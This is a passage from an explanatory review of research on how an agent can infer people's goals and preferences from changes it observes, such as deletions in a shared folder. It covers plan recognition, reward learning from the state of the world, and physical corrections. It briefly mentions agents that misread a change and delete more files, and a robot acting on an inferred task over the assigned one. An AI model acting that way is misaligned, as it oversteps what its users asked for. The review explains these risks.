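- To move it, he can use the drive or the network, and either takes two actions.
- To free disk space, he can delete an old file in one action. Copying the folder first makes it two.

| Goal | Cost with the copy | Cost without it | Δ | P(O given G) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up the project | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.88 | 53% |
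| Move it to a new computer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 30% |
| Free disk space | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 16% |

The 2009 rule would eliminate freeing disk space as a goal but would not distinguish between the other two. The 2010 method ranks the backup above moving the project, because copying to the drive is the only easy way to make a backup but one of two equally easy ways to move the project.

The cost difference can also measure scope, because every action that a goal doesn't need counts against that goal. If the colleague had also copied two unrelated projects, the lowest-cost backup plan that included all three copies would cost 3, while a plan without the extra copies would cost 1. Δ would rise from −2 to 2, and the likelihood would fall from 0.88 to 0.12.

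Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem. In one, someone stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of twenty words. When the observer saw only 10% of the actions, or about one action, the right word always ranked first, but on average six words tied for that place. The average fell to about two words with half the actions visible, and close to one with all of them. These results used a planner that guarantees an optimal plan, which took at least twenty minutes per problem. A planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than a minute, but it never ranked the right word first from 10% of the actions.

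Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published a similar method in psychology, also in 2009, which they called inverse planning. Like Jeon and colleagues, they use Bayes' rule with noisy rationality as the likelihood, so that an observer can find the goal that best explains a person's choices. Ramírez and Geffner note that this requires the value of every action in every state for every goal, and a complete record of the person's actions from the start. Their own method tolerates gaps in the record, but it assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the observer and the person both know the starting state.

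### When only the effects are visible

An agent that returns to a changed folder often has no record of the actions that changed it. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, note that agents in areas such as simulated robot soccer cannot see one another's actions directly and have to infer them from changes in the environment. Researchers treat this inference as a separate problem, called activity recognition. Albrecht and Stone leave it out of their survey and assume that the observer has some way of identifying actions, so the methods they cover do not help the agent work out what was done to the folder.

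If only the resulting state is visible, the observer has to consider every sequence of actions that could have produced it:

P(state | goal) = sum over sequences of P(state | sequence) × P(sequence | goal)

Summing over all the possible action sequences can give a different answer from considering only the best one. Suppose someone wanted to remove five temporary files and could either run one clean-up command at a cost of 1 or delete the files one at a time at a total cost of 5. With β at 1, each sequence has a weight of exp(−cost), which is 0.37 for the command and 0.0067 for five deletions in a particular order. But the files can be deleted in 120 different orders, whose weights sum to 0.81. By this calculation, the person more probably deleted the files one at a time, even though the command is the most likely single sequence.

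Ramírez and Geffner's formula uses only the most efficient plan of each kind and would favour the command. They describe this as an approximation that works well when efficient plans are much more probable than inefficient ones. Adding up the probabilities of all the plans has a weakness too, because it counts 120 nearly identical plans as separate options.

The sum also takes a lot of computation, because few of the things a person might do lead to exactly the state the observer sees. Lopez-Brau and colleagues' model of event reconstruction simulated complete journeys and discarded the ones that did not fit. On a grid of 49 squares with two entrances, it used over 300,000 simulated journeys for each goal.

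Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, reduced this to ten. Their observer sees a single snapshot of someone partway to a goal and knows neither the goal nor where the person started. The method saves work in three ways:

- It simulates only journeys that pass through the observed state, by joining a possible past to a possible future.
- It builds the past backwards from the observed state. At each step it favours earlier states from which a person with that goal would probably have come, and then corrects the weights for having favoured them.
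- It plans only from states that come up in the simulation, instead of working out in advance what the person would do everywhere.

Chandra and colleagues work backwards, an idea they took from computer graphics. Few of the rays that leave a lamp reach the camera, so graphics programs start at the camera and trace the light back to its source.

Chandra and colleagues report that ten samples per goal give results of comparable quality with 30,000 times fewer simulations. They measured the distance between the ten-sample estimate and one from 1,000 samples, on a scale where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap. The distance was about 0.03 for the grid with two entrances and 0.36 for a harder problem with lettered blocks. The older method, which simulates complete journeys, gave 0.06 and 0.985 with ten simulations. The newer method is therefore much more accurate, but its error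 is still considerable on the harder problem.

The blocks problem closely resembles the missing files. Someone is spelling a word with blocks when a fire alarm makes them leave the room, and the observer has to judge from the blocks on the table which word they had in mind and which blocks they had touched. Chandra and colleagues recruited 200 people for each of three experiments, including this one, and found strong correlations between people's judgments and the method's. This shows that the method makes inferences much as people do, but people's inferences could be wrong. The method also only constructs pasts in which someone was pursuing one of the listed goals. If a passer-by had knocked the blocks into their present arrangement, the method would still explain the arrangement as an attempt to spell a word.

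### Failed plans and faulty observations

*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) attributes flaws in observations to the person's erratic behaviour and the limits of the observer's senses. Pereira distinguishes missed actions from noisy observations, which are actions or facts that may not belong to the plan. For instance, a faulty sensor may report something that did not happen.

People also fail to reach their goals. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, point out that earlier planning-based methods cannot handle irreversible failures because they assume the goal always remains achievable. In Ramírez and Geffner's formula, if no plan can include the observed actions and still reach the goal, the cost is infinite and the likelihood is zero. An observer using this formula would conclude that someone who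 permanently deleted a file could not have wanted to keep it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead model a person who plans only a little way ahead. The simulated person considers a limited number of possibilities, carries out a promising partial plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer keeps a collection of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that predict the next observation well. The observer also allows for a chance that any observation is wrong.

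In one test by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a person in a maze needs keys to unlock the doors between them and three gems. In one run, the person wants the blue gem and spends a key on the first door on the way to it, without realising that they need to collect two other keys. The blue gem is now out of reach, but the method still identifies it as the goal. For an agent in a shared folder, half-finished or ruined work can still be evidence of what someone wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn more generally that machines should not take a person's failure to reach a goal as a sign that they never had it.

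In a pilot study, eight people watched ten runs, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged the goal as each run went on. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with the method's, and at 0.51 with those of a method that assumed noisy rationality at every step. With only eight people, the size of that gap is uncertain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried the method on runs by five real people. After three quarters of each run, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze, which had three goals, and 73% of the time in a word-spelling task with five.

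These errors all come from poor planning. Once the simulated person has a plan, they carry it out exactly. The model therefore cannot represent a slip in Norman's sense. If somebody deletes a file by pressing the wrong key, an observer using this model can only suppose that the deletion was part of a short-sighted plan, or that the observer has misread the folder and the file is still there.

### What benchmark scores leave out

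Researchers usually test goal recognition on Ramírez and Geffner's collection of problems or variations of it. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) object that planners of a similar type produced all the observations, and that these collections do not include different routes to the same goal. A method might score well only because it suits the routes those planners tend to produce.

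Abdelwahed and colleagues generated five plans for each goal and tested a leading method based on landmarks, which are facts that every plan for a goal must make true at some point. In one example, the method had to identify which of four block towers was the goal, with half the actions hidden. It succeeded on only one of the five plans for building that tower.

For the whole collection, they counted a goal as solved only if the method succeeded on a certain share of its plans. They then calculated how many of the goals the method selected were correct:

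| Share of actions visible | At least one plan in five | All five plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 93% |

Abdelwahed and colleagues also report 81% at 10% visibility when the required share is zero, but any method meets that requirement. Part of the fall from 57% to 13% is expected because succeeding five times is harder than succeeding once, so the results don't show how much of the older scores came from planner bias. They do show that success with one route to a goal doesn't reliably predict success with another when most of the actions are hidden. People can tidy a folder in many ways, and an agent that sees only the result has less evidence than the method had in these tests.

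These benchmarks also omit accidents. Some add incorrect observations, but every problem is based on a plan for one of the listed goals. A method can therefore get a perfect score without having to recognise that nobody wanted what happened.

### The missing "no goal" explanation

The omission starts with the definition of the task. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* states that the standard definition assumes that one of the listed goals explains the observations. Pereira and Abdelwahed and colleagues make the same assumption. It is harmless if the observer knows that a person is carrying out one of a few familiar tasks, but an agent that finds an unexpected change doesn't know this.

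The colleague and his three possible goals provide another example, again with invented figures. The project folder holds one large file, which he could delete to free disk space, and 39 small ones. This time the command history shows only that he deleted one of the small files, an analysis script. If he is freeing disk space, that is one wasted action, so Δ is 1 and the likelihood is 0.27. If he is backing up or moving the project, he also has to recover the script, so Δ is 5 and the likelihood is 0.0067.

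The posterior probability that he wanted to free disk space is then 95%. Deleting a small script frees hardly any space, but it harms the other two goals more, and the three probabilities have to add up to 1. The agent might go on to delete other files to help him.

Kautz acknowledged in 1991 that his theory assumes all acts are purposeful, although people make mistakes and change their minds. He suggested adding an explanation called "Error" for each action, so that the observer could treat any action as either part of a plan or a mistake. But each error explains only one action. If a misdirected clean-up command deletes five files, an observer who sees five deletions needs five errors to explain them, or just one plan to tidy the folder. The smallest-set rule will always select the plan. To avoid this, the list of possible explanations has to include accidents that have several effects.

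In the probabilistic version, suppose the agent assigns a prior of 0.1 to a slip that deletes one of the forty files at random, and 0.3 to each of the three goals. The slip would delete this particular script with probability 1/40. The posterior probability of a slip is only about 3%, compared with 93% for freeing disk space.

The figure is so low because a likelihood of 0.27 implies that more than a quarter of people freeing disk space would delete this script. The formula compares the optimal plan that includes the deletion with the optimal plan that doesn't, and leaves out the 38 other small files that a person could have deleted just as pointlessly. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this. If a goal has four optimal plans and only one fits the observations, their formula gives the observations a probability of 1/2, whereas counting the plans would give 1/4.

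If the agent instead counts one sensible plan for freeing space and 39 others that each include one needless deletion, the likelihood of deleting this script drops from 0.27 to 0.024. With a similar count for the other two goals, the posterior probability of a slip rises from 3% to 19%. Adding an accident to the list helps little unless the agent spreads each goal's probability over its possible plans as carefully as it spreads the accident's probability over the files.

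A change that every listed goal makes improbable may be even more improbable as an accident, so by Sober's argument about improbable observations, the agent can't call it accidental on that ground alone. The colleague may also have had a goal that isn't on the list, such as removing a password that the script contained. If the agent gives that goal a prior of 0.01, taken equally from the three listed goals, and assumes that it would certainly have led him to delete the script, the goal's posterior is about 44%, and that of a slip falls to 11%.

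An agent therefore needs to allow separately for accidents and for goals it hasn't thought of. It cannot work out how likely an unknown goal is from the costs of plans, because it doesn't know what the plans would be for. But it can look for other changes that an accident would not explain, such as a new version of the script that reads the password from somewhere safer.

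## Inferring preferences from the state of the world and from corrections

Plan recognition explains a change by inferring the goal somebody was pursuing when they made it. An agent can also learn what a person wants in general, and then check whether the change fits those preferences. If the agent has good reason to think a researcher wants to keep her raw data, and it disappears, an accident is more plausible than it would be for files she never cared about.

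What people have left intact is some evidence of what they want. Shah and colleagues point out that people have usually been living in an environment for some time before a robot arrives, and have already arranged it partly as they want it. If a vase in the middle of a busy room is unbroken, people have probably been walking around it. The robot can learn this without seeing anyone walk or being told about the vase.

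### The likelihood of the present state

To use this evidence, the robot needs to know how probable the present state would be if the person had a particular reward function. It sees only the end of the story, so it has to consider every trajectory (a full sequence of states and actions) that could have led there. For a reward function r, the probability of one trajectory is:

P(trajectory | r) = P(first state) × product over steps of [P(action | state, r) × P(next state | state, action)]

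Noisy rationality supplies the probability of each action. The probability of the next state describes how the world works, including anything that happens by chance. The likelihood of the present state is then a sum:

P(present state | r) = sum of P(trajectory | r) over all trajectories that end in the present state

This is the sum over action sequences from plan recognition, with a reward function in place of a goal.

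Suppose a researcher's disk fills up every day, and the quickest way to free space is to delete the raw data. If she doesn't care about the data, she deletes it each day with probability 0.5. If she wants to keep it, that probability is 0.02. The agent initially considers it equally likely that she wants the data or doesn't care about it. If the data is still there after one day, the probability that she wants it rises to 66%. After five days it is 97%, because someone who didn't care would leave the data alone that long only about 3% of the time.

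If the disk had plenty of space, neither kind of researcher would have had a reason to delete anything. The data would survive in both cases, and the probability would stay at 50%.

### Searching for the reward function

Shah and colleagues call their algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It looks for the feature weights that make the present state most probable, and improves them step by step. For each possible past, it works out which adjustment to the weights would make that past more probable. It then averages the adjustments, giving each past a weight equal to its probability given the present state and the current weights:

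gradient of ln P(present | weights) = sum over pasts of P(past | present, weights) × gradient of ln P(past | weights)

The gradient is the direction in which a small adjustment raises the probability fastest. A prior pulls every weight towards zero, so the algorithm attributes a preference to the person only if the state provides some evidence for it.

The number of possible pasts grows very quickly with the number of steps. Four possible actions per step give about a trillion action sequences over twenty steps. The algorithm avoids listing them by moving forward one step at a time and keeping a running total for each state, which merges all the pasts that pass through that state. This works only if there are few enough states to list.

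The result is a single best guess for the weights, with no measure of confidence. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that samples many possible sets of weights. It was slower and noisier in early trials, so they did not pursue it, but they note that it could show which preferences are uncertain and let the robot ask about those.

### Five tests

The inferred reward function was fitted on the assumption that the person was steering towards the present state, so it will probably rate that state highest, and a robot that followed it alone would often do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore also gave the robot an instruction, which usually left out something its owner, Alice, cared about. The robot added the reward from the instruction to the inferred reward, with a factor to set the balance between them.

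The tests used small grid worlds and compared the algorithm with three alternatives. One robot followed only the instruction. Another was also penalized for any difference from the features of the initial state. A third was penalized for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

| Test | Instruction only | Penalty for any difference | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the state |
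|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Batteries, full instruction | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, partial instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Distant vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

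In the first test, the robot has to reach a door without breaking the vase on the way. The algorithm infers that Alice dislikes broken vases, because she could have walked through this one and didn't. But a robot that just avoids changing things also protects the vase. The algorithm also wrongly infers that Alice slightly likes carpets, only because most routes to her door cross one.

The toy train example shows the difference between a state that someone wanted and one that nobody chose. The train is always moving, and the algorithm puts no weight on its position because no preference about the position would help to explain the present state. The robot that is penalized for any change breaks the train immediately, which keeps it where it was. An agent that restored yesterday's version of a log file because the file had grown overnight would make the same mistake. The algorithm avoids this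 mistake only because it has an accurate description of how the train moves. Shah and colleagues say that without such a description, it is hard to tell whether people produced a given feature of the state.

In the battery test, the train stops unless somebody gives it a new battery every ten steps. The train is running, and one of the two original batteries is gone. The algorithm infers that Alice wants the train to run, and the robot delivers the remaining battery even when its instruction mentions only the door. Both penalty methods treat using a battery as damage. But the algorithm also infers that Alice doesn't want batteries, since getting rid of a battery and running the train would leave almost the same traces. This inference does no harm here, but in a project folder, an agent that saw input files disappear as finished results appeared could conclude that the researcher doesn't want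 input files and delete the rest.

In the apple test, the robot gets no instruction. Alice's basket was empty at the start and now holds two apples, and the robot correctly infers that it should pick more. The evidence is a change that people made, since apples in this small world reach the basket only if somebody carries them. Shah and colleagues doubt that robots should always act on such inferences, because a robot might do a task it inferred instead of the one Alice set.

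The algorithm fails the last test. The vase is far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal, but it lies on the robot's route. Alice would have had no reason to go near the vase, so its survival is no evidence of what she wants. The algorithm gives broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walks through the vase. The algorithm was right that it had no evidence, but a single best guess near zero can mean either that Alice doesn't mind broken vases or that the robot doesn't know whether she does.

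People also want some things that nobody arranged. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it.

The researchers designed each world to bring out one property of the algorithm, and they gave the algorithm hand-written features and complete knowledge of how actions work. A success therefore shows that this kind of inference is possible, and the failure shows a real gap. The results don't measure how often the algorithm would be right in an ordinary house or folder.

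### The starting state and the time horizon

In those tests, the robot knew where Alice and everything else had started. An agent that recorded a folder's contents on Monday and looks again on Tuesday similarly knows the starting state. Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with a uniform prior, which treated every starting state as equally likely, and the robot behaved correctly in all five worlds.

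Surprisingly, the distant vase's survival now counts as evidence that Alice wanted it intact, because she might have started at the robot's door, and her shortest route could then have gone through the vase. The spurious preference for carpets also nearly disappeared, because the algorithm considered many pasts in which Alice didn't cross one. But the uncertainty weakened some correct conclusions. For example, the basket might already have held one or two apples, in which case Alice had picked fewer and presumably cared less about them.

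The algorithm also needs a time horizon, the number of steps for which Alice has been acting. If the assumed horizon is too short, almost any goal could explain what she did, and the algorithm learns little. If it is too long, the effect depends on the kind of preference. The algorithm still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived for 100 steps is stronger evidence of care than one that has survived for ten. Two apples picked in 100 steps suggest that Alice hardly wanted apples, so the robot does worse at picking them. The algorithm does even worse with the batteries, because the only explanation left is that Alice waited until the 98th step to replace one, and hardly any reward function would lead her to do that.

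A shared folder has no single horizon, because the researcher may have worked in one subfolder every day this month and not opened another for two years. An agent that assumed the same horizon for both would mistake neglect of the second for careful preservation.

### Where accidents enter

Events that Alice doesn't choose can enter the model only through the probabilities of the next state. In the raw-data example, suppose the data has disappeared by the end of the fifth day. If only the researcher can delete it, the probability that she didn't care about it is 91%. If faulty synchronisation software also deletes it with probability 0.1 on any day, whatever she wants, the probability that she didn't care drops to 68%.

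If the data is still there after five days, though, the probability that she wants it stays at 97% despite the fault, because the fault reduces the chance of survival by the same factor for both kinds of researcher. When accidents are equally likely to destroy wanted and unwanted things, they weaken the evidence from what is missing but not from what remains, so an agent can put more trust in a preference inferred from surviving files.

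The calculation's accuracy depends on which accidents somebody has included in it. If nobody includes the synchronisation fault, the agent will attribute all the fault's effects to the researcher's wishes. More generally, a person's actions alone are not enough to distinguish what they want from the errors they make.

### The present state as a choice

Jeon and colleagues interpret the same evidence differently, treating the present state as one that people have implicitly chosen from all the states the environment could be in. In their example, a carpet lies next to a paved path to the robot's goal. If the carpet is pristine, people must have avoided walking on it, and the robot should too. This inference works because walking on that carpet leaves marks. In the vase room, walking on a carpet leaves no trace, so the robot can learn little from the state about how Alice feels about carpets.

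In this version, a state's probability depends on the average reward of the pasts that end in it:

P(state | r) = exp(β × average reward of pasts ending in that state) / sum of the same quantity over all possible states

Jeon and colleagues describe this as almost the same as the original method, but the two can give considerably different answers. Suppose somebody could remove the five temporary files with one command at a cost of 1, or one at a time, in any of 120 orders, at a cost of 5. Doing nothing is the only alternative and has no cost, β is 1, and the person is equally likely to value the files' removal at 3 or at 0. If the agent finds the files gone and adds up the probabilities of the pasts, it assigns a 64% probability to the person having wanted them gone. If it averages the rewards first, the probability is 95%.

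A single command could have removed the files, and the sum gives that command proper weight. The average counts all 121 ways of removing them as equally typical, so removal looks laborious and therefore deliberate. An agent that treats effort as a sign of intention needs to know how much effort the easiest method takes.

### Simulating the past with learned models

The original algorithm has to list every state, which is impossible for a real room or a walking robot. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list with neural networks. One network predicts which action led to the present state, and another predicts the previous state from the present state and that action. The algorithm alternates between them to work backwards to a possible past. It then simulates how a person with the currently assumed reward function would act from there,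 and compares the features of the backward and forward trajectories.

If the vase is intact but the current guess is that the person likes broken vases, the backward journey contains an intact vase and the forward journey contains a broken one, so the algorithm lowers the reward for broken vases. It stops changing the weights when the two journeys match. Another network learns the features from examples of movement, although the researchers supplied them by hand when they repeated the grid-world tests. In those tests, the new algorithm, Deep RLSP, succeeded wherever the original had.

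Lindner and colleagues then used simulated bodies: a pendulum to balance, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged "hopper". They trained a controller on the true reward, took a few states from its runs, and tested how well each method could recover the behaviour from them. The table gives the average score from a single state. Higher scores are better, but scores for different bodies aren't comparable.

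| Task | Controller trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Staying close to the observed features | Standard imitation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

The imitation method also received the action taken and the state that followed. The scores are averages of three runs and vary a lot. For the pendulum, the standard error is almost as large as the average.

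A simpler method assumes that the present state is good and tries to keep its features similar, without reasoning about the past. It beat Deep RLSP on three of the four tasks, which is less surprising given that every observed state came from a controller working as intended. If some states had come from a cheetah that had just tripped, copying them would have taught the agent to trip. The simpler method failed in several of the grid worlds, where some features of the state were incidental.

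Reasoning about the past did help with less obvious skills. Deep RLSP learned from one state to balance the cheetah on its front leg, while the simple method produced nothing similar. The state included the speed of each joint, and the low speeds showed that the cheetah was holding the position rather than passing through it mid-flip. A single state was much less informative for a jumping cheetah, and the algorithm needed 50 to match the jump fairly closely. A snapshot of a folder rarely contains anything like speed, though a list of recently modified files comes close.

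To save computation, Lindner and colleagues dropped a term that corrects for luck. In the original algorithm, this term compares an action's actual outcome with all its possible outcomes, so that a person gets no credit or blame for an outcome they couldn't foresee. The term is zero when actions have fully predictable results, and it averages out over many outcomes. An agent looking at one unexpected deletion would do better to keep the term, because it has only one outcome to judge from and that outcome may have been bad luck.

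Lindner and colleagues mention two further limits that matter for shared environments. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, its state doesn't show how clean he would like it to be. Their algorithm also assumes that one person produced the state, but in most places several people act at once and interfere with each other. A folder arranged by two colleagues with different habits may not match what either of them wants.

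### Inferring a rule from a half-tidied shelf

People also leave evidence of how they want things arranged when they tidy only part of a room. In *ConSOR* (2023), a robot starts with some objects already in containers, sorted by a rule such as grouping pantry items by type of meal. The robot has to infer the rule from those objects and put the remaining ones where they belong. More than one rule can fit. If one shelf holds oats and honey and another holds pasta and tomato sauce, the shelves could be for breakfast and dinner, or for sweet and savoury food. Olives would go on the second shelf under either rule, but salted crackers that the owner eats at breakfast would go on the first shelf if the rule is based on meals and on the second if it is based on taste.

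*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) adds earlier observations of the same person arranging objects. These can settle a choice that the current shelf leaves open, just as a prior can decide between two explanations that fit a change equally well.

*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) presents a formal language for the relative positions of objects, and an algorithm that learns rules in that language from examples of people placing things. In the paper's study with people, the language could capture the rule a person had in mind, and learning from examples had advantages over relying on the rules people wrote themselves. These results are a reason not to rely entirely on a researcher's own description of how she organises her files.

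In the *ConSOR* task, all the objects already in place follow the owner's rule, so the robot doesn't have to determine whether somebody put the honey on the wrong shelf by mistake. If it found a rule that fits nineteen objects out of twenty, it could flag the twentieth as a possible accident, but that would be a different task. The twentieth could also be the only object whose place somebody thought about individually.

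### Corrections that are partly accidental

So far the agent has had to guess whether anybody meant the change. When a person moves a robot's arm by hand, the robot can tell who acted and when, and usually that they acted on purpose, but not which parts of the movement they meant. For example, someone who pushes the arm down to bring a cup closer to the table may also accidentally tilt the cup.

Robots have traditionally treated a person's push as an accident, giving way while the person pushes and then returning to their original path. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people correct both a robot of this kind and one that learned from their pushes. People used less force on the learning robot and spent less time correcting it. They also rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the other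 robot. But the researchers had told everyone to correct the robot, so every push was deliberate, and the study doesn't show what a learning robot would do if somebody bumped into it.

The learning robot first estimates the whole path the person had in mind, by smoothly bending its own path in the direction of the push. It then compares the features of the two paths:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × (features of the person's path − features of the robot's path)

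This rule treats every part of the correction as intended. Suppose a push raises "closeness to the table" by 0.30 and "tilt of the cup" by 0.10, on scales from 0 to 1. The robot will conclude that the person wants the cup both lower and tilted.

In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a remedy in which the robot assumes that the person means to change only one feature at any moment. The remedy is needed because real users don't make corrections that isolate exactly what they want to change, according to the abstract quoted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). The robot estimates how well an attempt to change each feature alone would explain the push. After some simplification, this amounts to picking the feature that changed most and ignoring the others. In the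 example, the robot would learn about the table and treat the tilt as an accident.

Losey and colleagues first tested the rule on a simulated person who wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot during 5.24 steps on average when it learned from every feature, and during 3.56 when it learned from one at a time. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the robot behaved identically under both methods.

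They then asked twelve people to correct a real robot arm as it carried a cup. The researchers chose the right behaviour and showed it to the participants beforehand, so the purpose of each correction was known. In one task only the height was wrong, and in the other both the height and the angle were wrong.

When both features were wrong, the one-at-a-time robot ended up with weights closer to the correct ones (p < 0.0001). When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the angle alone, as intended, but significantly worse at learning the height. In both tasks it made fewer adjustments in the wrong direction, and people felt they had less to undo. The time and force that people used did not differ significantly. The study had only twelve participants, eleven of them from technical backgrounds, so it can't settle which rule is better in general.

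### When a person means two things at once

A rule allowing only one intended change at a time still did best when two things needed changing, because a correction lasts for many steps and the robot picks a feature afresh at each one. If the person wants the cup both lower and more upright, the robot may learn about the height first. Once the height is right, the angle accounts for most of the remaining correction, so the robot learns about that.

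Several changes to a folder often arrive at once. Suppose the researcher deletes five old drafts and changes one setting in a configuration file, intending both. An agent that accepted only the larger change as deliberate would treat the setting change as a mistake and might reverse it. She would then have to change the setting again before the agent had any sign that she meant it.

The rule also needs a common scale for comparing changes. Losey and colleagues adjust their features so that all are equally sensitive, which makes the largest change easy to find. There is no obvious way to compare five deleted drafts with one altered setting. The deletions affect more files, but the setting may have a far larger effect on the next run.

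The person may also be correcting for something that the robot cannot represent. If the robot has features for the table and the cup but none for people, and somebody pushes its arm away from their body, it will attribute the push to one of the features it has. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, observe that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot still assumes that one of its hypotheses is right. They have the robot estimate how well its features explain a correction, and learn less from the correction when they explain it badly. Similarly, an agent that finds a change that none of its explanations fits could leave its view of the researcher's wishes mostly as it was.

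QuickLAP, a system built by Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, combines a user's physical correction of a robot with whatever the user says while making it. A language model identifies which features the words refer to, and the robot uses this to interpret the correction. A short message attached to a change in a shared folder could similarly help an agent interpret the change.

### Moving the object, and choosing the moment

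Two studies from late 2026 look for clearer evidence in corrections. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) have the person correct the scene instead of the robot's path. The robot repeats the same movement while the person rearranges the objects until the movement is acceptable. Because the robot's movement stays fixed, only the objects that moved can explain the edit.

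In one test by Ngui and colleagues, a cup stands next to a laptop and the robot has to learn to avoid only the laptop. Correcting the robot by moving its arm takes the arm away from both objects, and none of the models tested could learn from such corrections that only the laptop mattered. With examples in which the laptop was moved instead, one model, which had hand-written descriptions of where each object was relative to the robot's hand, learned a preference close to the right one. Two others, which had to work out such relations themselves, learned to avoid too wide an area.

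The researchers generated all the examples themselves, so every edit was deliberate and affected the right object. The robot would have learned the same thing from somebody who accidentally knocked the laptop aside while reaching for the cup. Still, the result suggests that an isolated change is easier to interpret than one that comes with many others. If a researcher moves only one file, the agent has fewer possible reasons to consider than if the researcher reorganises the whole project.

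*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) considers when people step in as well as what they do. The data are 876 corrections by 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. One model learned from the corrected motion by assuming that, at each moment, the person preferred it to what the robot had planned. Another learned from the motion before the correction by assuming that the person liked it less and less until they intervened.

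Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the estimate closest to the true goal, but each kind did nearly as well alone, and the differences were not statistically significant. The motion before the correction predicted when a correction was coming more accurately than the corrected motion did, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds against 1.2. Most of the results held for people whose corrections the models had not seen. Wang did not test whether a robot that used these models would behave better.

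An agent in a shared folder can often see when a change happened, even if it did not see who made it. A deletion two minutes after the agent saved a faulty file looks like a response to that file. The same deletion at three in the morning, when the clean-up job runs, is probably not a response. But all 876 corrections came from people who had decided to step in, so they don't measure how much weight to give timing when a change may not have been deliberate.

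## What a change cannot reveal, and changes made to mislead

The methods described so far infer what someone wants by assuming something about how people turn wants into actions, usually noisy rationality. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that without such an assumption, behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

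### The same behaviour from different wants

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which is everything that turns those wants into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

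Suppose a researcher deletes her drafts folder. She may have wanted the drafts gone, or she may have wanted to delete the cache folder next to it (temporary copies that software can recreate) and selected the wrong one. Let e be the probability that she selects the wrong folder, and suppose she was equally likely to want either one gone. Then:

P(wanted the drafts gone | drafts deleted) = (1 − e) / ((1 − e) + e) = 1 − e

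An agent that assumes a 1% error rate concludes with 99% confidence that the person made the change deliberately, while an agent that assumes 50% can't tell, because each agent's confidence reflects the error rate it assumed.

More observations alone don't show whether a deletion was deliberate. Suppose the drafts folder fills up ten times and she deletes it every time. Someone who wants the drafts gone and rarely errs would do this, but so would someone who wants the cache gone and nearly always selects the wrong folder. If the agent treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, both explanations stay at 50%.

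More observation resolves some other ambiguities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that an observer can determine someone's reward function, apart from an added constant, by watching them in two environments that work differently enough. But the observer needs to know how the person chooses.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example from poker. Alice holds a very strong hand and Bob is betting confidently. She calls, which means matching his bet and comparing cards. She may want to win money, and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests that he will. These aims are opposites, but they lead to the same action. Somebody who could see how she reached her decision could tell which aim she had. In a shared folder, a search for "how to empty the cache" just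 before the drafts vanished would be evidence of this kind.

### Why the simplest account doesn't settle it

It is natural to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By that measure, some absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
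- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always takes the worst option.

Each adds only a few lines to a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with supporting argument, that a sensible account is probably longer, because it has to record how strong each human bias is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

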